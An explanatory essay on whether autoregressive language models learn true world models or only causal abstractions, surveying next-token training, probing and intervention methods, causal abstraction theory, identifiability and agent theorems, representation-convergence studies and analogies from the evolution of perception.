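# Do autoregressive language models learn true world models or only causal abstractions of their data?

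## What it means for a language model to model the world

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Systems such as GPT, Claude and Llama are first trained only on this task, using an enormous body of text. Yet they learn to answer questions about geography and follow the moves of a chess game, and researchers who look inside them often find patterns of numbers that mirror the map or the board. Researchers disagree about whether these patterns track the process that produced the text or a coarser version of it that is good enough for prediction, and some doubt that the patterns model anything.

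### Predicting the next token

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a network with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Given the prefix "So long and thanks for", the network assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. A model is autoregressive if it generates a sequence by predicting each token from those before it. The probability of a whole document is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so a network that predicts next tokens also assigns a probability to every possible document.

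Training compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. The penalty for one token, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. For a sequence with T predictions, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The toy network's loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". A procedure called gradient descent then nudges the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on more text.

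Over a large enough body of text, the average loss is lowest when the network's probability for each token matches how often that token actually follows the context. A network can therefore lower its loss through well-judged uncertainty as well as correct guesses. The formula includes only tokens, not boards, cities or planets. If a network comes to represent such things, it does so because the representation helps predict tokens, or as a by-product of something that does. Jurafsky and Martin give mixed examples of what a network can learn from prediction. Completing "The square root of 4 is" calls for arithmetic, and completing a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* calls for a fact about Virginia Woolf, while "The professor said that" may teach the network to link professors with male pronouns.

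After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The debate about world models is mostly about pretraining, because prediction is the model's only task at that stage.

### Looking inside the network

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as a running total. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then adds to the vector twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block processes what has accumulated at the current position. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function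 converts the scores into probabilities.

The vectors in between are the model's activations. The weights are fixed after training but the activations change with every input, so any record of where the pieces stand in this game would be in the activations.

Researchers look for such records with probes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity off a model's activations. The researcher feeds the model many texts for which the quantity is known, stores the activations at some layer, fits the probe to part of them and tests it on the rest. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not much more, and Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain why in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. A powerful probe may compute something that the network never computed, which is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes. Even a linear probe shows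 only what the activations encode, not whether the network uses it. For example, a network's activations could have two parts, with a perfect map of the city in one part, while all the later layers take their input from the other.

Activation interventions address that gap. The researcher changes the model's internal state during a run and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, the researcher runs a model on a phrase about the Colosseum and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a phrase about the Eiffel Tower, which would normally lead it to predict "Paris", but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the prediction changes to "Rome", the overwritten component carries information about location that the rest of the network uses. These results also need careful interpretation, because an overwritten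 value can push the network into a state that it never enters in ordinary use, and, as Ferrando and colleagues note, other components sometimes compensate for the change and hide its effect.

An early experiment combined both kinds of evidence. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network, of an older type than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The value of a single neuron predicted whether a review was favourable. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that value. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) treats the neuron as a very small model of one part of the world, the reviewer's mood.

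### The world, the text and the network

Li and colleagues insist on distinguishing the world from the data, a distinction that work on probes often blurs. A room with two light bulbs and a window, an example from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), illustrates the difference. Suppose someone occasionally looks into the room and records which bulbs are on and whether the room is light, but never mentions the daylight outside, and we then train a language model on this log.

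The data-generating process is the part of the world that produced the training sequences. Here it includes the two bulbs, the daylight, the rule that any one of these three is enough to light the room, and the habits of the person with the notebook. A world state is one full configuration of what the sequence is about. The room has eight possible states, one of which is bulb one on, bulb two off, and no daylight.

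A world model is an internal representation of world states and how they change, which the network uses to make its predictions. The word "internal" excludes systems like the program Li and colleagues describe, which predicts every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They point out that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. The word "uses" excludes information that a probe can find but the later layers ignore. Li and colleagues add two checks against trivial findings. An equally simple probe should fail on the raw input, since otherwise the network has only passed along what was already there. It should also fail on the output, since otherwise the task itself almost forced the network to form the representation. Their own definition is looser in one respect, since it requires a representation of states but not of how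 they change. Other authors use different definitions.

A world model is veridical if it represents every distinct state of the world differently and relates those states as they are related in the world. For example, a room with three bulbs, each on or off, has eight possible states. A veridical model of the room would have a different internal state for each, and would move from each one to the correct next state when bulb one is switched off. A model that recorded only whether any bulb was on would merge the seven states in which at least one is on.

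Li and colleagues think of a world model as a homomorphic image of the process behind the data, meaning a copy that preserves structure but may merge states. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by its position on a floor plan, which drastically simplifies the real living room. A veridical model is the limiting case, an isomorphic image, in which no states merge. How demanding this standard is depends entirely on how finely the world is described, so calling a model veridical means little unless the states are specified. A small network might well have a veridical model of a board game whose states are the positions on the board, but nothing will ever have one of a living room whose states are the arrangements of every atom.

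### Seeing, doing and imagining

The relations between states include causal ones, and the usual way to write those down is a structural causal model: a set of variables, an equation that gives the value of each variable in terms of its causes, and some outside influences left to chance. For the room, Rubenstein and colleagues write:

B₁ = E₁,  B₂ = E₂,  L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃)

B₁ and B₂ equal 1 when bulbs one and two are on, and L equals 1 when the room is light. E₁ and E₂ stand for whatever turns the bulbs on, E₃ stands for daylight, and each of the three behaves like the toss of a fair coin. The equations have a direction, because turning on a bulb lights the room but lighting the room does not turn on a bulb. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged, so removing bulb one means setting B₁ = 0.

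*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about such a system into three levels. The lowest is seeing, written P(y | x). For example, a visitor opens the door and sees that the room is lit. The room is lit in seven of the eight equally likely states, and bulb one is on in four of those seven, so the probability that bulb one is on rises from 1/2 to 4/7.

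The next level is doing, written P(y | do(x)). Suppose the visitor carries in a lantern, which sets L to 1 whether or not either bulb is on. The room is light again, but the light is no evidence about bulb one, so the probability that it is on stays at 1/2.

The highest level is imagining, or counterfactual reasoning. Suppose the room is light and bulb two is off. Would the room have been light if someone had removed bulb one beforehand? Since bulb two is off, the light must come from bulb one, daylight, or both. These three cases are equally likely and two of them include daylight, so the answer is 2/3. If we asked only what happens when someone removes bulb one while bulb two is off, the answer would be 1/2. The counterfactual answer is higher because we know the room was light, which makes daylight more likely.

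A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the simpler kinds, but Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation alone can settle what an intervention would do. These differences affect what people expect from a world model. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that uses models of the solar system as examples. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions at a later date. Only a simulator that includes gravity can calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. People call all of these "world models", and that alone causes a good deal of disagreement.

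### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a coarser causal model that merges states or variables of a finer one but still gives the right results for interventions at its own level. For example, engineers describe a litre of gas by its temperature and pressure instead of modelling its roughly 10²² molecules individually. A single temperature covers a vast number of molecular arrangements, but both descriptions give the same result when someone heats the gas.

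Rubenstein and colleagues turn this into a test with two routes. Along one, intervene on the molecules, let the detailed model run its course, and then work out the temperature. Along the other, translate the intervention into coarse terms first ("heat the gas") and let the coarse model give the temperature directly. Both routes have to end in the same place. In symbols,

τ(P[do(i)]) = Q[do(ω(i))]

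for every permitted intervention i, where P[do(i)] is the distribution over detailed states after the intervention, Q is its counterpart in the coarse model, τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

Many natural-looking ways of merging variables fail. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets gave contradictory results. The total combines LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but move the risk of disease in opposite directions, so total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart.

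Even temperature works as a causal abstraction only if we ignore some unusual cases. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average, and the occupants would notice, but the abstraction ignores such arrangements. What a model can leave out also depends on which interventions one cares about. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) describes an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups, and a coarse model keeps only each group's total. The totals are enough for deciding which campaign advertisements to run, but the model has no operation that corresponds to changing one particular voter's vote. Beckers and Halpern, who wrote the 2018 paper, accept that which differences count as inessential is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder".

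The term has a second use that is easily confused with this one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, applies the same mathematics to the inside of neural networks. There the detailed system is the network with all its activations, and the coarse model is an algorithm that a researcher proposes as a description of what the network computes. Similarly, one can describe a computer by the bits in its memory or by the program it runs. Researchers test the proposed algorithm with activation interventions, in which they change the activations that supposedly hold one of its variables and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

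If such tests showed that a network trained on medical reports calculates heart risk from a single internal quantity, total cholesterol, that algorithm would be an excellent abstraction of the network but a bad abstraction of the human body. The question of whether language models learn true world models or only causal abstractions is about the second relationship, between the learned model and the world. Research on how an algorithm relates to a network still supplies much of the evidence, because researchers have to find out what a network has learned before they can compare it with the world.

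### A different question from "understanding"

Public argument about language models tends to focus instead on whether they understand language. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and others reply that the models do understand. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

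Whether a system has a veridical model or an abstraction does not settle whether it understands. An engineer who thinks about gases in terms of temperature understands them through an abstraction. A few lines of code that store the exact position in a game of tic-tac-toe contain a veridical model of the game, but hardly anyone would say that the code understands it. Even proponents of world models do not always claim that the models are veridical. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained on it learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of people and their circumstances, which sounds much more like an abstraction. Li and colleagues would drop the word "understands" because it causes misunderstandings, and would ask instead about representations that experiments can test.

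There are three views on that narrower question. The first, which Bereska and Gavves list as the "simulation hypothesis", is that a network optimised hard enough for prediction will recover the process that produced its data. The second is that the network learns an abstraction of that process, because prediction preserves only the distinctions that affect the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) defends a version of this view in which the network reproduces the already compressed picture of the world that human writers have. The third, sceptical view is that networks hold correlations and local rules, which can make text likely without forming a consistent account of states and how they change. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) accordingly argues that anything resembling a world model in these networks is fragile and confined to narrow domains that the training data cover well.

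## The view that good prediction recovers the process behind the data

The first view, the simulation hypothesis, is that good enough prediction recovers the process behind the text. Sutskever argued for it in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). In his account, the network seems on the surface to learn only statistical correlations, but to compress them really well it has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". The more accurate its predictions, he says, the higher the resolution of this representation.

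The pseudonymous writer janus had reached a similar position six months earlier, in *Simulators* (2022), by asking what a perfect predictor would be. *Simulators* compares a language model to the laws of physics, and the characters and scenes in its output to the things those laws govern. On this view, training pushes a network towards the step-by-step rule behind the training text. The ideal network would have that rule and could use it to simulate situations that never came up in training.

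The process behind the data includes the people who wrote it. A network gets a lower loss by predicting a writer's mistake than by correcting it, which is why janus describes the aim of training as realism rather than truth. A network that perfectly recovered the process behind an astrology forum would have an excellent model of astrologers. Whether it also had a model of the planets would depend on whether the planets affected what the astrologers wrote.

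### The argument from compression

A predictor can also serve as a compressor. If a network assigns probability p to a token, a coding scheme can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. The "all" to which the toy network gave a probability of 0.44 takes about 1.2 bits, and the "that" to which it gave 0.08 takes about 3.6. The total over a document is the network's loss in different units, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

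There is a limit to how small the file can get, because the average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q)

Here P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the network's. The entropy H(P) is the uncertainty that remains however good the predictor is. The divergence D(P ‖ Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when the network's probabilities match the true ones. The process that generated the text, treated as a rule for assigning probabilities, therefore has the lowest possible loss. In this sense, janus equates guessing the right theory of physics with minimising predictive loss.

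In practice, a network can't match the probabilities by rote. If it could, matching them would prove little. As janus points out, counting what came next would be enough given unlimited examples of every starting condition. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different contexts of ten tokens, and nobody has ever written most of them. A network also has a limited number of weights, so it has to use regularities in the data to store the same information in less space, and it has to handle contexts it has never seen.

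The argument's final step is that the regularities in text come from what caused the text, so the most compact account of the text is an account of those causes. Sutskever's example is a detective novel that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the culprit. The name is much easier to predict by following the clues than by counting which names followed similar sentences in other novels.

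That step is also the weakest. Matching the true probabilities determines what a network outputs but not how it computes it. The probabilities are also those of the text, which may omit part of the process that produced it. In the example of the room with two bulbs, the observer never mentions daylight. If each visit is independent of the last, a network can reach the lowest possible loss on this log by treating whether the room is lit as a coin toss whenever both bulbs are off. Nothing in such a network corresponds to daylight, because the effect of daylight looks random to anyone who has only the log.

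janus raised both difficulties and left them open. Most texts omit much of what led to the next word, and many different "laws of physics" may fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere.

### Theorems about hidden variables

Several researchers have tried to replace the last step with a proof. They ask whether the hidden variables behind some data are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine what they are.

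How well a model fits the data is not enough to identify the hidden variables that produced it. Suppose two hidden numbers, drawn independently from the same bell curve, determine everything in the data. Rotating the pair by thirty degrees gives two new numbers with exactly the same joint distribution, so a model built on the new pair fits the data just as well as one built on the true pair. A more general version of this construction works for continuous hidden variables of any distribution.

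Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, propose that a preference for simplicity can lead a network to recover the process behind its data. They write every variable as a string of bits with the values +1 and −1, so they can write any function as a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a function is the number of bits in its largest product. Copying one bit has degree 1. Checking whether two bits match has degree 2, because the answer is their product. If a network computes something in stages, its total degree is the sum of the degrees of the stages. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network learns the solution with the lowest total degree among all those that fit the data.

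With a single task, this bias works against world models, because computing the hidden variables first is never simpler than solving the task directly. With many tasks, the network can compute the hidden variables once and reuse them, and the bias favors doing so once the total complexity saved across tasks exceeds d², where d is the number of hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction amounts to many tasks at once.

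But a network could still reuse a scrambled version of the variables. If the tasks are drawn uniformly at random from all possible functions, using any reversible scrambling is, on average, exactly as simple as using the true variables. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the draw favours, even slightly, tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the simplest solution then contains every true hidden variable, except that their order may change and some signs may flip.

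The theorem assumes that the data are an invertible function of the hidden variables, meaning that each hidden state produces exactly one observation and each observation comes from exactly one state. Even the log of the room violates this assumption, since the entry for a room with a bulb on is the same by day and by night. Ordinary text violates it constantly, because people can describe one event in many ways and one description can fit many events. The theorem also assumes that training finds the simplest solution, and that the functions that are simple for the network's architecture are also the ones that are simple in the world. Even where the theorem applies, it recovers only the states of a world model, not the causal relations among the variables or the rules by which the states change.

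*I Predict Therefore I Am* gives up strict invertibility and deals with next-token prediction directly. In its model of text, a set of hidden concepts c, such as topic and sentiment, gives rise both to the context x and to the next token. The concepts may cause one another in any way. The theorem describes f(x), the vector from which the network computes its prediction:

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

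The bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts, given the text so far. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. If this is right, the network's internal state is a linear function of what an ideal reader would believe about the concepts, which would help explain why simple linear probes work as often as they do.

This requires the network to match the true next-token probabilities, and the context and next token together must almost determine which concepts are involved. Certain single tokens, taken alone, must also provide little information about the concepts. Most of that information must therefore come from the context, which is more plausible when the context is a long article than when it is only the opening words. It is not plausible for every concept, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* mentions a speaker's intent as something that may be impossible to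 infer from the words.

The matrix A can also lose information because it maps a very long list to a much shorter one. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, but the vectors in language models typically have thousands of entries, so different states of belief can end up as the same vector. The theorem shows that a good predictor reflects the concepts behind the text, but not that it keeps them all distinct. A separate theorem, central to the abstraction view, concerns which distinctions next-token loss preserves.

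### Theorems about agents

Other theorems start from what a system can do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by removing a bulb, and the agent decides again, knowing what has changed. The agent's regret is the gap between its average score and the best achievable average.

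Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent has no regret under any such intervention or any random mixture of them, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects the score, including both the graph of what causes what and the probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments in which some variable makes no difference to the average score.

The proof looks for mixtures at which the best decision flips. For example, an agent might have to bet on whether the room is light. With bulb one removed, the room is light with probability 3/4, but we don't know that. We remove bulb one with probability q and otherwise force the room to be dark, so the room is light with probability 3q/4. A perfect agent bets on "dark" when this is below 1/2 and on "light" when it is above, so it switches at q = 2/3. Seeing the switch there tells us that the unknown probability is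 1/2 divided by 2/3, which is 3/4.

An agent with small regret gives an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt's theorem can apply to systems that only predict, because it covers tasks in which the decision has no effect on the environment. But nobody has established that language models meet its premise of low regret after interventions on the world. Language models cope with a wide variety of situations, but training produces low loss on text like the training text, which guarantees nothing about regret after an intervention. Pearl's point about passive observation applies here. The theorem can support a conclusion about a language model's causal model only if there is evidence that the language model is robust to interventions.

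A successor, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, concerns agents that pursue goals over many steps. The agent gets a goal such as "reach this state, then that one", with up to n steps in the sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The researchers offer it either-or goals and watch which branch it goes for, because the choice reveals which branch is likelier to succeed. From enough choices they can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

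√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle sequences of 11 sub-goals, and at most 0.07 if it can handle 101. For rare transitions, the error can be large compared with the probability.

This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and rules that never change. It also assumes that the agent is good at a whole family of goals. Real agents are good at some goals and bad at others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the overall guarantee with guarantees about single transitions, based on how well the agent does at short goals built around each one. This is more realistic, but the guarantees vary from one transition to another.

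A language model in pretraining is further away still, since it pursues no goals and its outputs have no consequences. Richens and colleagues also show that when an agent's goals extend only to the very next step, even perfect behaviour carries no information about the transition probabilities. This seems to count against language models, because next-token prediction looks like such a task. But the agent in that result outputs only an action, whereas a language model outputs its probabilities. Those are probabilities of tokens, so they amount to a model of the text, which leaves open whether they also amount to a model of the world.

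Developers now train many language models further to carry out long tasks, and those systems are more like the agents in the theorem. If they turn out to have world models, though, prediction may not be the only cause. Both theorems show only what an observer could work out from behaviour, so they don't locate anything inside a network.

### Do different networks converge?

If good predictors all recover the same process, they should grow more alike, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They treat images and text as projections of one underlying reality, much as Sutskever treats text, and conjecture that networks trained on either are converging on a shared statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things.

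Their main test used Wikipedia pictures and captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Language models that predicted text better had a larger overlap with the vision model. They proposed three reasons: more tasks leave fewer solutions that work for all of them, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to find simple solutions.

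Huh and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world in which observations correspond one-to-one to events. The proof is about contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In the best such network, the similarity between two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

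This measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. The number is the same whether a camera or a writer recorded the events, so the two networks end up with the same similarities. However, most language models are not contrastive learners, and knowing which events occur together doesn't show which one causes the other. Huh and colleagues acknowledged other limits, including that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that the best overlap in their test was 0.16 out of a possible 1.

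In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the trend is an artefact of network size. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, and with only about a thousand items, even unrelated sets of long vectors have some similarity by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so extra layers make a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

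Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this greatly changed the results for measures of global similarity, which compare the layout of all the items at once. The correlation between one common global measure and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

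Even the remaining agreement is rather coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about one per cent of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In a small collection, both kinds of model may match a car with the same other car because the collection has nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model matches it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Longer captions increased the overlap, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

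*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the contrast between local and global. It joins all the items in each model into the tree with the shortest total length. More capable models agreed more on which items the tree connected directly, although this is a global property. They agreed much less on the lengths of the connections. The disagreement is therefore partly about the words "local" and "global", since in both studies networks largely agree on which items belong together and differ on how far apart they are.

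That is weaker than the original hypothesis, and it is also what one would expect if vision and language models had learned similar abstractions, since two networks can agree because they merge the same states. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes convergence on a shared statistical model from recovery of the structure of reality, and argues that the second, stronger reading of the Platonic hypothesis is not yet justified.

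### What the view predicts

Under all three views, a probe will find information about the world in a network's activations, but the views differ on what should happen as prediction improves. If good prediction recovers the process, a network close to the lowest possible loss should represent different states of the world differently, even when the differences don't affect the text that follows. Under the abstraction view, the network may continue to represent those states identically, however much text it is trained on. The recovery view also implies that networks trained on different records of the same world should develop representations that match in fine detail, which vision and language models have not done so far.

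This view's most useful prediction is that a network that has learned the real rule should keep giving right answers in unfamiliar conditions, where a network with local rules has no precedents to follow. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a case where training covers only some of the possible hidden states. If knowing the hidden variables makes a task sufficiently simpler, a solution that uses the true variables makes no errors on the remaining states. The simplest direct solutions also fit the training data perfectly, but they do worse on those states than answering zero every time.

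Zhang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on moving objects, some following a parabola and some colliding. An ordinary transformer learned to predict the motion with almost no error on its training data. So did a version in which they had replaced some of the network's internal functions with ones better suited to simple physical laws. When the objects had new sizes and starting speeds, the modified network was more accurate. Both networks had predicted the training data about equally well, so good prediction on that data cannot explain the difference.

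## The view that prediction keeps only the distinctions that affect the text

Two networks can predict their training data equally well and still behave differently on new inputs, as the experiment with moving objects showed. The abstraction view builds on this fact. It holds that a network must distinguish states of the world that lead to different text in order to predict well, but does not need to distinguish states that lead to the same text.

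Suppose a street is in one of three equally likely states: it is raining, a sprinkler is running under a clear sky, or neither. People who write about the street complete "The street is" with either "wet" or "dry". They write "wet" 90% of the time when it is raining or the sprinkler is running, and 10% of the time when neither is happening. If the training text contains only sentences like this, a network that merges rain and sprinkler into a single state ("something is wetting the street") can predict the text just as well as a network that keeps them apart.

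### The argument and its premises

The general argument has four steps:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the network assigns to tokens.
2. If two states of the world lead to the same probabilities in every context that the training covers, a network can merge them without raising its loss.
3. The lowest possible loss therefore fixes a network's internal states only up to equivalence for prediction. The network must keep non-equivalent states apart, but it can treat equivalent ones either way.
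4. Training also favours simple solutions, and a network is simpler without distinctions it has no use for, so those distinctions disappear.

Nobody disputes that the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities of tokens. But two networks with identical outputs can have different weights, so gradient descent can change them differently at the next step. Training may therefore favour one of them even though their losses are equal.

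The claim about equivalent states is also correct, but exact equivalence is rare. A difference that has no effect on the next word may affect a word several pages later, as when a running sprinkler leads to a mention of the water bill. The loss includes that later word too, so two states are equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for all the text that might follow. When the training text is a large part of the internet, that probably leaves only differences that never influence what anyone writes, such as the positions of individual water molecules in a puddle. A network that merged only states that differ in these ways would still have a very detailed model of the world. The argument matters much more for differences that affect text rarely or slightly, and for those we need to know how much merging the states increases the loss.

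The step about the lowest possible loss describes an ideal that no trained network reaches. A trained network may therefore merge states that it should keep apart, and may also separate states that it could merge.

The abstraction view depends mostly on a preference for simplicity, for which the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues also relied on such a preference, but to argue for the recovery view. The two arguments are compatible, because with an unlimited supply of tasks every hidden variable eventually becomes useful for some of them. But Zhang and colleagues' preference is for simple functions, whereas the abstraction view needs one for internal states that store little information, and a network can have one preference without the other. The words "rain" and "sprinkler" enter a network as different vectors, and merging them takes some computation, so merging might well be more complicated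 than keeping them apart. In a transformer, later layers can also use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions, which reduces the need for a compact summary.

### An older dispute about perception

Psychologists have had much the same argument about animals. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains his reasoning with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog can have only a few different percepts, it does best to see very fresh and very salty pools as the same, because both are bad for eggs. Its perception then tracks how good the water is for eggs rather than how salty it is. Hoffman compares this kind of perception to the icons on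 a computer desktop, which help people use the machine by hiding how it works. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) states the claim as a theorem, in which a strategy that maximises expected payoff without estimating the true state of the world does better than one that estimates that state first.

Berke and colleagues replied that animals have more than one goal. If the same frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell fresh pools from salty ones. They argue that perception isn't flexible enough for the frog to see the pools differently whenever its goal changes. For example, knowing that the two lines in a visual illusion are equally long doesn't make them look equal. A fixed perceptual system that serves many goals should therefore become more truthful.

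Berke and colleagues tested this by simulating evolution. Each agent's genes determined whether it saw each of 11 possible amounts of a resource as red or green. A payoff function gave the value of each amount, and none of these functions only rose or only fell as the amount increased. The agent knew the current payoff function, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and chose a resource of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each of an offspring's 11 colour assignments had a one in a thousand chance of flipping. Berke and colleagues classed a strategy as veridical if each colour covered an unbroken run of amounts, such as red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions they tested.

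With a single payoff function, a veridical strategy was the most common one at the end of only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. The figure rose to 12% with five payoff functions, over half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. How much the payoff functions differed also mattered. In further simulations with two payoff functions, veridical strategies won every time if the curves overlapped by about a tenth, and 91% of the time if they overlapped by half.

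"Veridical" has an unusual meaning here, which weakens the result's apparent support for the view that prediction recovers the process behind the data. An agent with two colours can't tell all 11 amounts apart, so it could never be veridical in the strict sense. The agents evolved a coarse abstraction whose categories respected the order of the amounts. Even that depended on an assumption that similar amounts have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues point out that without this assumption, there would be no reason for evolution to favour orderly categories.

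Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, developed a mathematical theory that covers both sides of the dispute. He proved that an agent with a fixed set of percepts avoids all unnecessary error exactly when it merges only states that make no difference to any of its tasks, and he calls such perception "ecologically veridical". An agent with one task may need to preserve few distinctions, which is Hoffman's case. New tasks can add to the distinctions that matter but never remove any, which is Berke and colleagues' case. An agent with percepts to spare can also make useless distinctions without adding error. An agent with too few has to give up some useful distinctions, ideally those that matter least to its most common and important tasks.

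Angelucci and colleagues add in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that environments change. In their model, information that seems useless can therefore raise fitness, up to a point, and strategies that preserve the world's structure win in the long run. Similarly, a distinction that doesn't help a language model predict its training text may become useful later. But an animal lineage adapts to changes over many generations, whereas pretraining rewards a network only for predicting its current training text.

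In other respects a language model is quite like Berke and colleagues' agents. Each context is a separate task, and the model uses the same weights for all of them. An autoregressive transformer also processes each word without access to later words. So what it computes when it reads "the sprinkler came on" has to be useful whether the text goes on to discuss the street, the lawn or the water bill.

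### Detail at a price

Berke and colleagues limited their agents to two colours, but most real systems can represent more detail by using more resources. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, apply this idea to language models. They define world models as causal abstractions and argue that the amount of detail a model needs depends on the task. A rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether a spilled liquid will run left or right, but tracing its exact path takes a much more detailed one. They also cite a model of human planning in mazes that leaves out many of the walls that don't affect the route.

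Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models make a similar trade-off, though no one designed them to. A detailed model of the world takes a lot of computation to run, and the network needs only enough detail for the tasks common in training. They therefore expect its predictions to be good where a coarse model suffices and to get worse where the text depends on finer detail. They don't rule out that compression could recover the process behind the data, but they note that a dataset can be compressed in many ways.

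Yildirim and Paul's main illustration is a test of GPT-4 from 2023. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced the word "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. They suggest that the network may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works less well for less common phrases.

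GPT-4's sensitivity to wording is weak evidence for a coarse world model. A coarse model of physics might leave out friction or the ball's material, but it should treat a ball and a sphere alike, because an abstraction omits inessential differences. Sensitivity to wording fits better with the sceptical view that networks hold correlations between words. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models do.

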